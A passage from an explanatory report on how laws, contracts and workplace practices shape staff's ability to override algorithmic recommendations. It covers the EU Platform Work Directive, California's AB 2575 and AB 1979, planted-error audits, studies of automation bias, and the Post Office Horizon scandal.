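The EU has gone further for companies that organise work through apps. Its Platform Work Directive covers food delivery, ride-hailing, cleaning, care work and translation. Article 10 of *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2024) requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee automated decisions about their workers effectively. Those staff must have the competence, training and authority to do so, including the authority to override those decisions. They also "enjoy protection from dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment" when they exercise these functions.

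Suppose a delivery platform's software recommends suspending a courier after a week of late deliveries, and a reviewer rejects the recommendation because a bridge on the route was closed. The directive bars the platform from disciplining the reviewer for doing so. It covers systems that support decisions as well as those that make them, and it requires a human to take any decision to suspend an account. The courier has separate rights to an explanation and a review, which work as an appeal.

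The invented bank's loan officer would get no such protection, because the bank doesn't organise its borrowers' work. A judge using a risk score or a nurse using a hospital's diagnostic software wouldn't get it either. Still, the directive may cover more companies than many employers expect. The Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) warns that a company can be covered if it provides services through a website or app and uses automated systems to organise the work. An agency that assigns care workers to shifts through an app might therefore have to protect the coordinator who changes the schedule.

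The directive also reduces the need for somebody to complain. At least every two years, a platform must evaluate how these decisions affect workers, with their representatives involved. If it finds a high risk of discrimination or a breach of someone's rights, it must take steps to prevent a repeat, such as changing or abandoning the system. Under Robodebt, by contrast, staff objections didn't oblige anyone to test the calculation.

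A directive generally binds private employers only once a country has written it into national law. The deadline for this one was 2 December 2026. The Legal 500 said in late October that no country had fully done so. By late November, three countries had (Italy, Slovakia and Estonia), according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), and eight others, including Germany, had not published a draft. Lithuania then became the fourth of the 27 member states to meet the deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian report based on a count by the news site EUobserver. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the directive into effect.

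Most reviewers at European platforms therefore had no national law implementing their protection when the deadline passed. The European Commission can send a late government a formal warning and then take it to court. Human Rights Watch notes that the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany 34 million euros in 2025 for its delay in implementing a separate directive on protecting whistle-blowers.

Some countries may be late in implementing the directive on platform work only because of elections. Silvia Rainone, of the European Trade Union Institute, is more worried about Czechia, where she sees a serious risk that the government will use the directive's implementation to weaken labour law in other sectors. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) reports her warning and says the Czech labour ministry had not replied to EUobserver by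 publication. The directive's preamble, on EUR-Lex, rules out using implementation to reduce existing rights in this field.

### US rules on refusing care

Congress had passed no significant law on AI in healthcare by May 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). But since January 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs Medicare, has required private Medicare Advantage insurers to consider the patient's own medical history, the treating doctors' recommendations and the clinical notes when deciding what to cover. Before an insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary, a physician or other suitable professional with relevant expertise must review the case. In February 2024 guidance, the agency said that insurers may use software to predict the length of a stay but may not end payment on the prediction alone.

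California's SB 1120 applies a similar principle to state-regulated health plans and insurers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2024 (BenefitsPRO, *California governor vetoes PBM bill and private equity deal review bill*, 2024), and it took effect in January 2025. Software may not itself deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent health professional must make that decision based on the patient's individual circumstances.

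These rules give the reviewer a duty to decide, not just permission to disagree. But they exist to protect patients and concern refusals of care. They set no minimum time for a review and don't protect staff whose managers dislike the result. An insurer could have a physician make every denial, as UnitedHealth claims in the nH Predict litigation that it does, and still hold the coordinators who prepare the files to a length-of-stay target.

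### California's vetoed protection for clinicians

In 2026 California's legislature passed AB 2575, a bill that would have protected clinicians who override AI. Its author, Assemblymember Liz Ortega, said nurses had told her that their bosses expected them to follow the AI's output. She told Capitol Weekly (*AB 2575*) that nurses got the blame if they followed it and it was wrong, or they "override the machine and then they risk retaliation".

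In the June version of the California Legislature's bill *Health care services* (2026), an employer could not retaliate against a worker in direct patient care "based solely on" the worker overriding or relying on a clinical decision support system. Such a system produces a prediction or recommendation that informs a patient's care. Workers could complain to the state's Labor Commissioner. If a patient sued over harm from the system, the developer or hospital could not escape liability by arguing that a clinician's failure to override it had broken the chain of causation, but they could still argue that the clinician shared the fault.

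To help staff disagree with a system, the bill also let them ask for a summary of how it produced its output, how it had been validated and what its known limits were. An earlier draft would have required employers to tell staff in writing that they could override the system, but amendments removed that requirement. The June text did not specify how much time staff should have.

The California Hospital Association, the California Medical Association and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. David Simon of the hospital association said a clinician whose override harmed a patient would be "insulated from remedial actions". Ortega replied that staff would still have to meet the standard of care, the level of skill and caution the law expects of a clinician.

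The June text of the bill supports Ortega on careless decisions. Suppose a nurse had dismissed a sepsis warning without looking at the patient, who then died. The hospital could have disciplined the nurse for not examining the patient, because the bill left that duty intact. It would have had to show what the nurse did wrong, and disagreeing with the software would not have been enough.

Biased decisions are harder to separate from the act of overriding. A doctor might examine every patient but reject recommendations for stronger pain relief more often when the patient is black. Each decision could look defensible, and only a comparison of many would reveal the pattern. Employers have reason to worry about this, as the weaker bail judges showed. Their objection would be decisive against a law that protected every override whatever the grounds, but it is weaker against one that protects the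 act of overriding and lets employers examine the reasons and compare how staff treat different groups.

The word "solely" also creates a problem for staff, because a manager who resents a nurse's overrides can usually cite something else, such as late notes. Even if such a law had covered Amber Lynch's job at naviHealth, the company could have pointed to missed paperwork deadlines. But if the bill had dropped the word, employers would have feared that one override could complicate any later dismissal.

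Newsom vetoed the bill at the end of September 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), he considered the "solely based on" standard impractical and said the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical standards. Whether an override met the standard of care is a medical question, but a new bill could refer it to a panel of clinicians. Newsom praised the bill's aims and urged legislators to return to the subject. Cost may also be an obstacle, since the Labor Commissioner's office had estimated its costs at 3 to 7 million dollars a year.

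Instead, he signed AB 1979, which takes effect in January 2027. Health facilities, clinics and physicians will have to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed professional exercises independent judgement whenever such a system informs care. A violation counts as unprofessional conduct, which the medical board and other licensing boards can punish. The law doesn't include AB 2575's ban on retaliation, so a physician whose employer expects adherence could risk retaliation for refusing the software's advice and board discipline for accepting it too readily.

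Another new law, California's SB 947, may give staff some indirect protection starting in July 2027. Employers will not be able to discipline or dismiss someone based only on software output, and a person will have to corroborate the decision with other evidence. For example, an employer could not dismiss a nurse solely because a program rated them poorly for frequent overrides. But a supervisor's own review can count as corroboration, and that supervisor may be the one who objects to the overrides.

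The federal Right to Override Act, which Senator Edward Markey introduced in October 2025, would require employers to allow clinicians timely overrides and provide training. It would also limit the sharing of data that show which clinician overrode the system, and bar retaliation for reporting concerns or for "appropriate" overrides, though someone would still have to decide which overrides were appropriate. Congress.wiki's *Right to Override Act* (2025) records no progress since the bill's introduction. In Illinois, the General Assembly's *HB4804*, also a bill, would give registered nurses access to the data and main factors behind any recommendation used in direct patient care.

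### What a labour contract can add

Unions can negotiate rules on AI without waiting for legislation. Nurses at 17 HCA hospitals negotiated a say over new technology, and New York nurses who went on strike in early 2026 also won contract terms on AI. A say over which software a hospital buys can prevent a bad purchase, but it doesn't by itself protect a nurse who later rejects the software's advice.

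A contract can be much more specific than a statute that has to cover every clinic in a state. It could name the software, cap the number of cases per shift and forbid discipline for an override if the nurse recorded a clinical reason at the time. The employer could keep the right to act when a nurse's reasons were careless or discriminatory. If the contract provides for arbitration, the union could take a dispute to someone outside the hospital. But a contract expires, and it covers only the workers it names, so nurses at a hospital without a union would get nothing from it.

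### One minute per case

Suppose a reviewer may refuse any recommendation but has one minute per case, and a supervisor asks about every refusal. The reviewer must finish 420 cases in a seven-hour shift. If 5% of the recommendations are wrong and each conversation with the supervisor takes ten minutes, a reviewer who spotted every mistake within the minute would average 1.5 minutes per case and finish only 280. Reading each file properly might take six minutes, which would reduce the total to 70 even without those conversations. The reviewer has permission to disagree, and nobody has threatened punishment, but the reviewer can keep up only by accepting nearly everything.

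| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Permission to override | Means | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes | Competence, training, authority, support | None |
| EU Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | Four countries met the deadline | Yes | Competence, training, authority, enough staff | Yes |
| Medicare Advantage rules | In effect since 2024 | Yes, when reviewing refusals of care | Relevant expertise | None |
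| California SB 1120 | In effect since 2025 | Yes, when reviewing refusals of care | Relevant competence | None |
| California AB 1979 | Starts in January 2027 | Yes | "Reasonable steps" | None |
| California AB 2575 | Vetoed | Yes | Information on request | If the override was the only reason for retaliation |
| US Right to Override Act | No progress since October 2025 | Yes | Timely overrides, training | For appropriate overrides |

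The Platform Work Directive comes closest to covering this reviewer, if they work for a platform in a country that has implemented it. A platform that allows one minute per case would find it hard to argue that it has enough staff for effective oversight. The supervisor's questions might also count as "other adverse treatment" if they follow only refusals and the lost time lowers the reviewer's performance score. But an employer has a legitimate interest in asking why staff overrode a system, and courts haven't yet decided when questioning becomes a penalty. Also asking about a random sample of acceptances would make the practice easier to defend and catch more mistakes.

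A reviewer who works for a bank can use only the "necessary support" argument under the AI Act, and not before December 2027. EU data protection law might help the applicant sooner. It gives people extra safeguards, including a right to human intervention, when an organisation makes certain decisions about them solely by automated means. Spain's data protection agency counts human involvement only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. An applicant could argue that a reviewer who had a minute and couldn't open the file wasn't meaningfully involved. If a court agreed, the bank would have a strong reason to allow more time, but the reviewer would have no claim of their own.

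In the United States, a one-minute review by a physician could satisfy the requirement that a qualified person decide, though the insurer would struggle to show that the physician had considered the patient's circumstances. It is also unclear whether such a review would meet the "reasonable steps" requirement in California's AB 1979. AB 2575, which Newsom did not sign, would have made little difference because it dealt with retaliation, and this reviewer overrides the algorithm too rarely to provoke any. The federal bill's requirement for timely overrides might apply to the time limit, depending on how regulators interpreted it.

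The European Data Protection Supervisor's advice to cap the number of cases per shift addresses the problem most directly, but it is guidance for EU institutions. A union could put the same cap in a contract. Either way, someone would need to check how long reviewers spend on each case. Article 26 of the AI Act will require deployers to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months. If those logs record when a reviewer opens and closes each case, an inspector could see that a bank had approved 420 recommendations at a minute each, whatever formal authority its reviewers had.

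## How the response to disagreement shapes default trust

A reviewer who has one minute per file will accept nearly all of the day's 420 recommendations. The bank's dashboard will show an adherence rate close to 100%, and a manager who has never watched the reviewer work could easily take that as proof that the model is good.

Default trust in a model can rest on checks of its results or on the absence of objections. A bank might check its lending model by comparing predictions with repayments, lending to a few randomly chosen applicants whom the model would decline, and having someone re-read files that officers passed without comment. Or it might trust the model because it has run for three years, officers hardly ever override it, and no complaint has reached the risk committee. In both cases the bank will tell a doubtful officer that the model is reliable, but only the checks could have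 shown that it wasn't. The absence of objections is weak evidence unless staff have time to find errors and can report them safely.

### How low override rates can raise trust in a faulty model

Suppose a bank's model is used in 1,000 cases a year and is wrong in 100 of them. In the first year, officers override 60 of these errors. Management then requires a written explanation for every override, and in the second year officers override only 40. The operations manager takes the drop as a sign that the model has improved and that officers who disagree with it are probably mistaken, so she starts requiring a second signature. In the third year, officers override 25. The model hasn't changed, but the number of errors reaching customers has risen from 40 to 60 to 75.

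A feedback loop may form when overriding the model becomes harder and staff do it less. Managers take the low override rate as evidence that the model is accurate, and staff then need a stronger case to override it. Researchers have tested parts of this loop, but no study appears to have followed an organisation through all of it.

The evidence is strongest that consequences change how often staff depart from recommendations. Penalising departures gives staff a reason to follow advice they doubt, and managers in a laboratory study did this by cutting bonuses. But freelancers in Almog's study accepted fewer recommendations when they were scrutinised, so an employer can't assume that monitoring staff always makes them follow recommendations more often.

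The idea that managers mistake a low override rate for accuracy is mostly inference, because there seems to be no experiment in which managers saw an override rate and then estimated the model's accuracy. At least one supplier, Afresh, recommends something close to this reading when it advises grocers to treat rising adherence as early evidence of better results. US bank supervisors used to regard a high override rate as a possible sign of a faulty model, and a manager might suppose that a low rate means a sound one.

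Two findings indirectly support the claim that an established system raises the burden of proof. The recruiting director interviewed by Lee and colleagues felt he had to defend any choice other than the recommended one. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, found that people were more willing to keep a method that had made mistakes if they had read that it was the usual one. Neither finding shows that a low override rate leads managers to demand more justification.

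The loop also depends on errors staying hidden, because in de Véricourt and Gurkan's model, visible false alarms can destroy trust even in a good machine. A bank sees which borrowers default but not which declined applicants would have repaid, so trust based on a lack of visible errors is more likely to last when the lending model is too strict than when it is too lenient.

### Two models with the same override rate

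In the second year of the example, officers overrode the model in 40 of 1,000 cases, or 4%. The bank would have recorded the same rate if the model had been wrong only 40 times and officers had overridden it in exactly those cases.

To tell the two situations apart, the bank can slip 50 cases into the officers' ordinary work whose recommendations it knows are faulty. It then counts how many of those recommendations the officers reject.

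| | Model wrong 40 times | Model wrong 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that officers override | 40 | 40 |
| Override rate | 4% | 4% |
| Errors that officers miss | 0 | 60 |
| Planted errors caught, out of 50 | about 50 | about 20 |

If officers catch 20 of the 50 planted errors, their detection rate is 40%. Dividing the 40 real errors they caught by 0.4 gives an estimate of 100 real errors. This estimate is rough because, with only 50 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 28% to 54%. The model might therefore have been wrong between about 75 and 145 times. Even the low end of that range means officers missed some errors.

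The bank has to leave out any of the 40 overrides that were mistakes. If 30 were correct and the detection rate is 40%, the estimate falls to 75 errors. The bank also needs to count how often officers reject good recommendations, since an officer who rejected everything would catch all 50 planted errors.

The main weakness of the test is that planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Suppose officers catch 80% of the planted errors, which are obvious, but only 40% of the real ones. If the model made 100 real errors, the officers would catch 40, and the bank would estimate the total at 50. The bank also can't plant a kind of error that nobody has thought of. Before the loan officer noticed the late insurers, no one at the bank would have known to plant an error of that kind.

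The test may also change the behaviour it measures. If the model is wrong in 40 of 1,000 cases, adding 50 faulty cases raises the share of bad recommendations from 4% to almost 9%. Officers who keep finding errors may start reading more carefully, which would lead the bank to overestimate how well they check in an ordinary week. Planting a few errors each month would reduce this effect, but the bank would need longer to get a result.

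A planted error can do harm if it reaches a customer. Officers who catch 20 of 50 planted errors will let 30 through, so the bank should use altered copies of closed files and ensure that no decision on them takes effect. A hospital should be even more careful, because a false recommendation about a patient on the ward could influence someone before the organisers can withdraw it. The bank must also remove the planted files from its records before anyone uses those records to retrain the model.

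Staff may reasonably resent a hidden test. The bank could tell them in advance that it will plant errors, without saying when, and promise to use only the combined result. Fifty planted errors spread across hundreds of officers can't show much about any one officer anyway. If managers disciplined officers for missed errors, officers might override more good recommendations to protect themselves, making the override rate even harder to interpret. The direct cost is a smaller concern. Even if each file took an officer forty minutes, the 50 files would cost the bank 1,500 euros.

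### Errors that experts leave in place

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) used planted errors to study how people check work. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student exercise that already had a grade of 5 out of 10. A list marked each of the five parts of the answer as correct or incorrect, so teachers could work out the fair grade. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct parts, which deserved an 8, and others saw one with a single correct part, which deserved a 2. The researchers randomly varied whether teachers read that a colleague or an AI system had given the 5, then asked what grade they would give.

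When the grade was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair grade, compared with 1.59 points for those who thought it came from an AI system. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the gap by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no measurable difference, although the estimate was imprecise.

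Even when the harsh grade carried a colleague's name, teachers left almost half of its three-point error uncorrected. Labelling the grade as AI-generated left about another tenth of the error in place. Most of the failure to correct the grade therefore had nothing to do with AI, and an employer that worries only about automation bias would miss the larger problem. Teachers also faced no penalty for changing a grade in the survey, so removing penalties for departing from a recommendation may not be enough to make staff correct errors they can see.

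In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou attributes the effect to people reading strictness in an AI system as competence. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. Teachers rated the grader's ability only after choosing their own grade, and they generally rated the human as more able than the algorithm, even when the grade was harsh. The effect seemed larger among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology, but Goulas and colleagues warn that some of these differences are uncertain.

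If loan officers behave the same way, they will be slower to correct a model that is too strict than a colleague who is too strict. Overly strict decisions are also the errors a bank is least likely to discover from repayments. But real lending files don't come with a list of which parts are right and wrong, and the researchers don't know whether that uncertainty would make experts rely more on AI or on themselves.

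The way an employer describes software can also affect how well people check its work. In a preliminary draft, *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 23% of whom said their organisation listed AI agents, programs that can act on their own, on charts of its staff or workflow. In a later experiment, 813 managers had 20 minutes to review up to five job descriptions or budget documents that contained errors. Some managers read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool, some that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had drafted them, and some that a human employee called Alex had.

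Across all 813 managers, these descriptions made no measurable difference. But among managers whose organisations already had AI agents on their organisation charts, accuracy scores were about 16% lower when they thought an AI employee had written the drafts than when they thought they had used an AI tool (a drop of 0.07 from 0.44). There was no comparable drop when they thought a human employee had written the drafts.

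Wiles and colleagues summarise the result as a 16% reduction in catching errors, but their score also counts false alarms. It combines recall, the share of errors a manager finds, with precision, the share of the manager's flags that are right. A manager who finds five of ten errors and wrongly flags two correct passages scores 0.59. With five wrong flags, the score would be 0.50, a 15% drop, even though the manager found the same five errors. In the experiment both recall and precision fell, so managers did miss more errors, but the 16% doesn't measure how many more.

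The managers whose organisation charts included AI agents accepted about half of the responsibility for documents from an AI tool. When the documents came from an AI employee, they accepted 9 percentage points less and assigned 8 points more to the AI system. A manager who signs a bad budget will still have to answer for it, because an employer can't discipline software.

Requests for another review rose from 50% to about 72%. Simple trust in the AI employee is a hard explanation to support, because a manager who fully trusted the draft would have signed it. The experiment paid managers for requesting a review when they had found less than half of the errors, and charged them when the request was unnecessary. Some may have correctly realised that they had done a poor job. Managers could learn of the problem from those requests in a firm with a second reviewer, but without one they would have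 to reject the draft or sign it.

The subgroup was small, with about 190 managers, or a little over 60 for each description, if its share of the experiment matched its 23% share of the survey. Their organisations had also chosen to put AI on the chart, and were more often large or in technology and finance. The researchers found that company size, industry and managers' use of AI didn't produce the same pattern, but something else about these organisations might. Other researchers have good reason to repeat the experiment before employers treat the result as settled.

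Knowing how accurate a system is can also make people less attentive. For an earlier paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software engineering job. They had to select applicants on mathematical ability alone, and he could check their choices against the applicants' test scores. He randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or an AI system that was right 100%, 85% or 75% of the time. The recruiters knew how accurate their system was.

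Recruiters with the 75% system spent more time on each application than those with the 85% system and followed the advice less often. They also made better assessments on a ten-point scale that took account of their confidence. They got slightly more decisions right, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the advantage. Recruiters did better with any of the systems than with no AI, and did best with the perfect system.

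Dell'Acqua explains the result with a model in which checking takes effort but always gives the right answer. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter and the effort of checking subtracts 0.1. If the AI leaves the recruiter 88% sure about an applicant, checking is worthwhile, because it yields 0.9 and accepting the AI's answer yields 0.88 on average. If a better AI leaves the recruiter 92% sure, accepting its answer yields more than checking. The recruiter saves the effort, but the employer gets a decision that is right 92% of the time instead of every time. In real work checking doesn't guarantee the right answer, so this model alone doesn't justify buying a worse system.

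The experiment is more useful as a warning that override rates can mislead. Suppose a model improves from 250 errors in 1,000 cases to 150, but staff relax and catch 20% of the errors instead of 60%. The number of errors that get through rises from 100 to 120, even though overrides fall from 150 to 30, which looks like a fivefold improvement.

### Mistakes by the usual method

Tariq and colleagues tested whether people judge a mistake differently when the established method makes it. They ran two experiments with 1,199 online participants in the United States. In the first, 594 people read about a college that used either human officers or an algorithm to screen applicants. The usual method had been in place for ten years, 85% of the field used it, and the college depended on it. Participants then learned that one of the methods, when tested on 100 past applications, had missed 16 of the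 30 students who went on to fail. The researchers varied which method was the usual one and which had made the mistakes.

In the second experiment, 605 people read about a factory that checked loudspeakers for faults. Either the human or the algorithm had missed 12 of the 30 defective loudspeakers. In both experiments, participants rated how serious the mistakes were and chose which method to use in future.

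| Usual method | Would still choose the human after the human's mistakes | Would still choose the algorithm after the algorithm's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions: human | 55% | 11% |
| Admissions: algorithm | 18% | 19% |
| Loudspeakers: human | 48% | 6% |
| Loudspeakers: algorithm | 7% | 31% |

When the human was the usual method, participants were far more forgiving of the human than of the algorithm. Describing the algorithm as the usual method removed that difference in the admissions experiment and reversed it in the loudspeaker factory experiment. It had less effect on how serious participants thought the mistakes were. They still judged the algorithm's mistakes more severely, but the difference on a six-point scale fell from 0.78 to 0.31 for admissions and from 0.69 to 0.23 for loudspeakers.

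For admissions, the ratings changed mainly because participants became harsher towards the human officer, while their view of the algorithm's mistakes barely improved. Managers might treat staff who override an established system similarly, forgiving the system's mistakes but seeing the person's mistake as evidence against using people. This is an inference, because participants judged a whole method rather than one employee's decision to depart from it.

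Some of the tolerance for the usual method is sensible. Ten years of use by most of an industry is some evidence, though weak, that a method works, and replacing one that an organisation depends on can be expensive. Even when the algorithm was the usual method, most participants wanted to replace it after its mistakes (81% in the admissions experiment and 69% in the factory experiment). But they had seen a test with known answers, which an organisation that relies on silence hasn't given its staff or managers.

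### The Post Office Horizon case

The British Post Office case shows what can happen when the law presumes that a computer is right. Its Horizon system, supplied by Fujitsu, was accounting software for branches and didn't recommend decisions. Sub-postmasters, who ran many of the branches, weren't Post Office employees. They couldn't override Horizon as a loan officer can override a recommendation, but they could dispute its figures, and the Post Office had to decide whether to believe them or the computer.

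Horizon showed shortfalls in branch accounts that sub-postmasters couldn't explain. The Post Office held sub-postmasters responsible for the missing money and prosecuted many of them. According to the Law Gazette, courts convicted more than 900 of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015. Some went to prison, and others paid fines or lost property.

English law presumes that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary, and the Post Office benefited from this. The classic wording of the presumption, given in Green's *Computer says guilty* (2023), is that "mechanical instruments were in order at the material time". Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required proof that a computer had been operating properly before a court could admit a document it produced. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform,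 recommended repealing that section, and the Post Office supported the change. One argument for repeal was that a sound prosecution might fail on a technical requirement.

Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* describes the threshold for rebutting that presumption as low. Once a defendant raised a real doubt, the prosecution would have to prove to the criminal standard that the evidence was reliable. But a sub-postmaster with an unexplained shortfall had no access to the records that might have shown a fault. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* explains that the bugs were known but not disclosed, which left sub-postmasters unable to rebut the presumption.

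A good overall record wouldn't have settled these disputes, because courts need to know how often the disputed figures are wrong. Suppose 10,000 branches submit accounts each month, and the software correctly reports shortfalls in 20 of them but wrongly creates shortfalls in ten others. The software is then right about 99.9% of the accounts, but one in three of the shortfalls it reports is false.

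If a court convicts someone because it presumes that the software worked, the conviction isn't independent evidence that it did. Hundreds of such convictions don't confirm it either, because they all depend on the same presumption.

The Post Office also resisted independent checks. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that in 2015 the Post Office was dismissing Second Sight, a firm of forensic investigators, and closing a mediation scheme for sub-postmasters. It then spent more than £100 million fighting the sub-postmasters in the High Court. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, published on Bentham's Gaze, reports that in December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that errors in Horizon could have caused apparent shortfalls. In 2024 Parliament passed an Act quashing convictions from the scandal.

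The presumption was still in place after many of the convictions had been overturned. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a 12-week call for evidence on whether to change it. Jo Hamilton, a sub-postmaster wrongly convicted of false accounting, argued in Computer Weekly's *Government calls for expert views on computer evidence* that the prosecution should have to prove that the computer was working. In September 2026 the web page for the Ministry's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) listed the call as closed, with no outcome, and no reform appears to have followed by late 2026.

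The Ministry of Justice has reasons to be cautious. Its press release, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, points out that a fraud trial can involve thousands of digital documents and that rape cases often depend on digital evidence. Requiring proof that every phone had worked correctly could delay those trials. The ministry therefore asked whether the law should distinguish a text message from a figure calculated by software. Horizon's shortfalls would be in the second category, where the software could create the apparent offence.

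It also blames the wrongful convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and says that a new rule couldn't stop someone from misleading a court. This is true, but the presumption made it easier to mislead a court by leaving out the bugs. Without the presumption, a prosecutor would have to either produce evidence that the software was reliable or lie about it. The Ministry of Justice accepts that changing the rule could help defendants challenge computer evidence.

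### When strong default trust is justified

A manager could reply that the bank should presume its model is right if the model is better than the officers. Horizon was faulty, but most of the bail judges made results worse when they overrode a more accurate algorithm. If staff are usually wrong when they disagree, requiring strong proof from them will prevent more mistakes than it causes.

Research on radiologists supports part of this argument. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average, although extra information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had already seen. Unless radiologists can learn to use the predictions better, the researchers recommend giving most cases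 to either a person or the AI alone, rather than to a person with AI assistance.

But people can give AI too little weight and still check too little. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which participants responded too weakly to AI predictions in general but made less effort when a prediction was confident. Telling such people to trust the AI more might correct the underweighting but reduce their effort further. Leaving the confident cases to the AI alone would avoid asking people for a check they don't make, but there would then be no overrides in those cases, and the organisation would have to find errors by testing the system itself.

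Even when staff have strong default trust in a model, strong evidence should still be able to override it. Suppose an officer finds something in a file that is ten times as common when the model is wrong as when it is right. If the model is wrong in 4% of cases, the finding raises the chance of an error to about 29%. If the model is wrong in 10% of cases, the same finding raises it to about 53%. A bank that mistakes a 10% error rate for 4%, because it has counted only overrides, will put the chance at 29% and dismiss an objection that is more likely to be right than wrong.

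To justify a strong presumption, the bank would first need results for the decisions it wants to protect. A trial like Zalando's could provide them, as long as the bank looked separately at the types of case where officers disagree most.

The bank would also need to know how many errors its officers can catch. If they caught all 50 planted errors, and those errors resembled real ones, a low override rate would be good evidence that the model was accurate. If they caught only 20, the bank could still trust the model for other reasons, such as its record on repayments, but it couldn't cite the low override rate. Someone outside the modelling team should be able to examine the software and its list of known faults, which the Post Office didn't give the people it prosecuted.

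The results would apply only to the model and the applicants the bank had tested. If several large insurers begin to delay hospital payments next spring, a test from this autumn will have included few of their customers. The bank should then repeat the test. Until it has the new results, it should require less proof than usual from an officer who presents a letter from one of those insurers.
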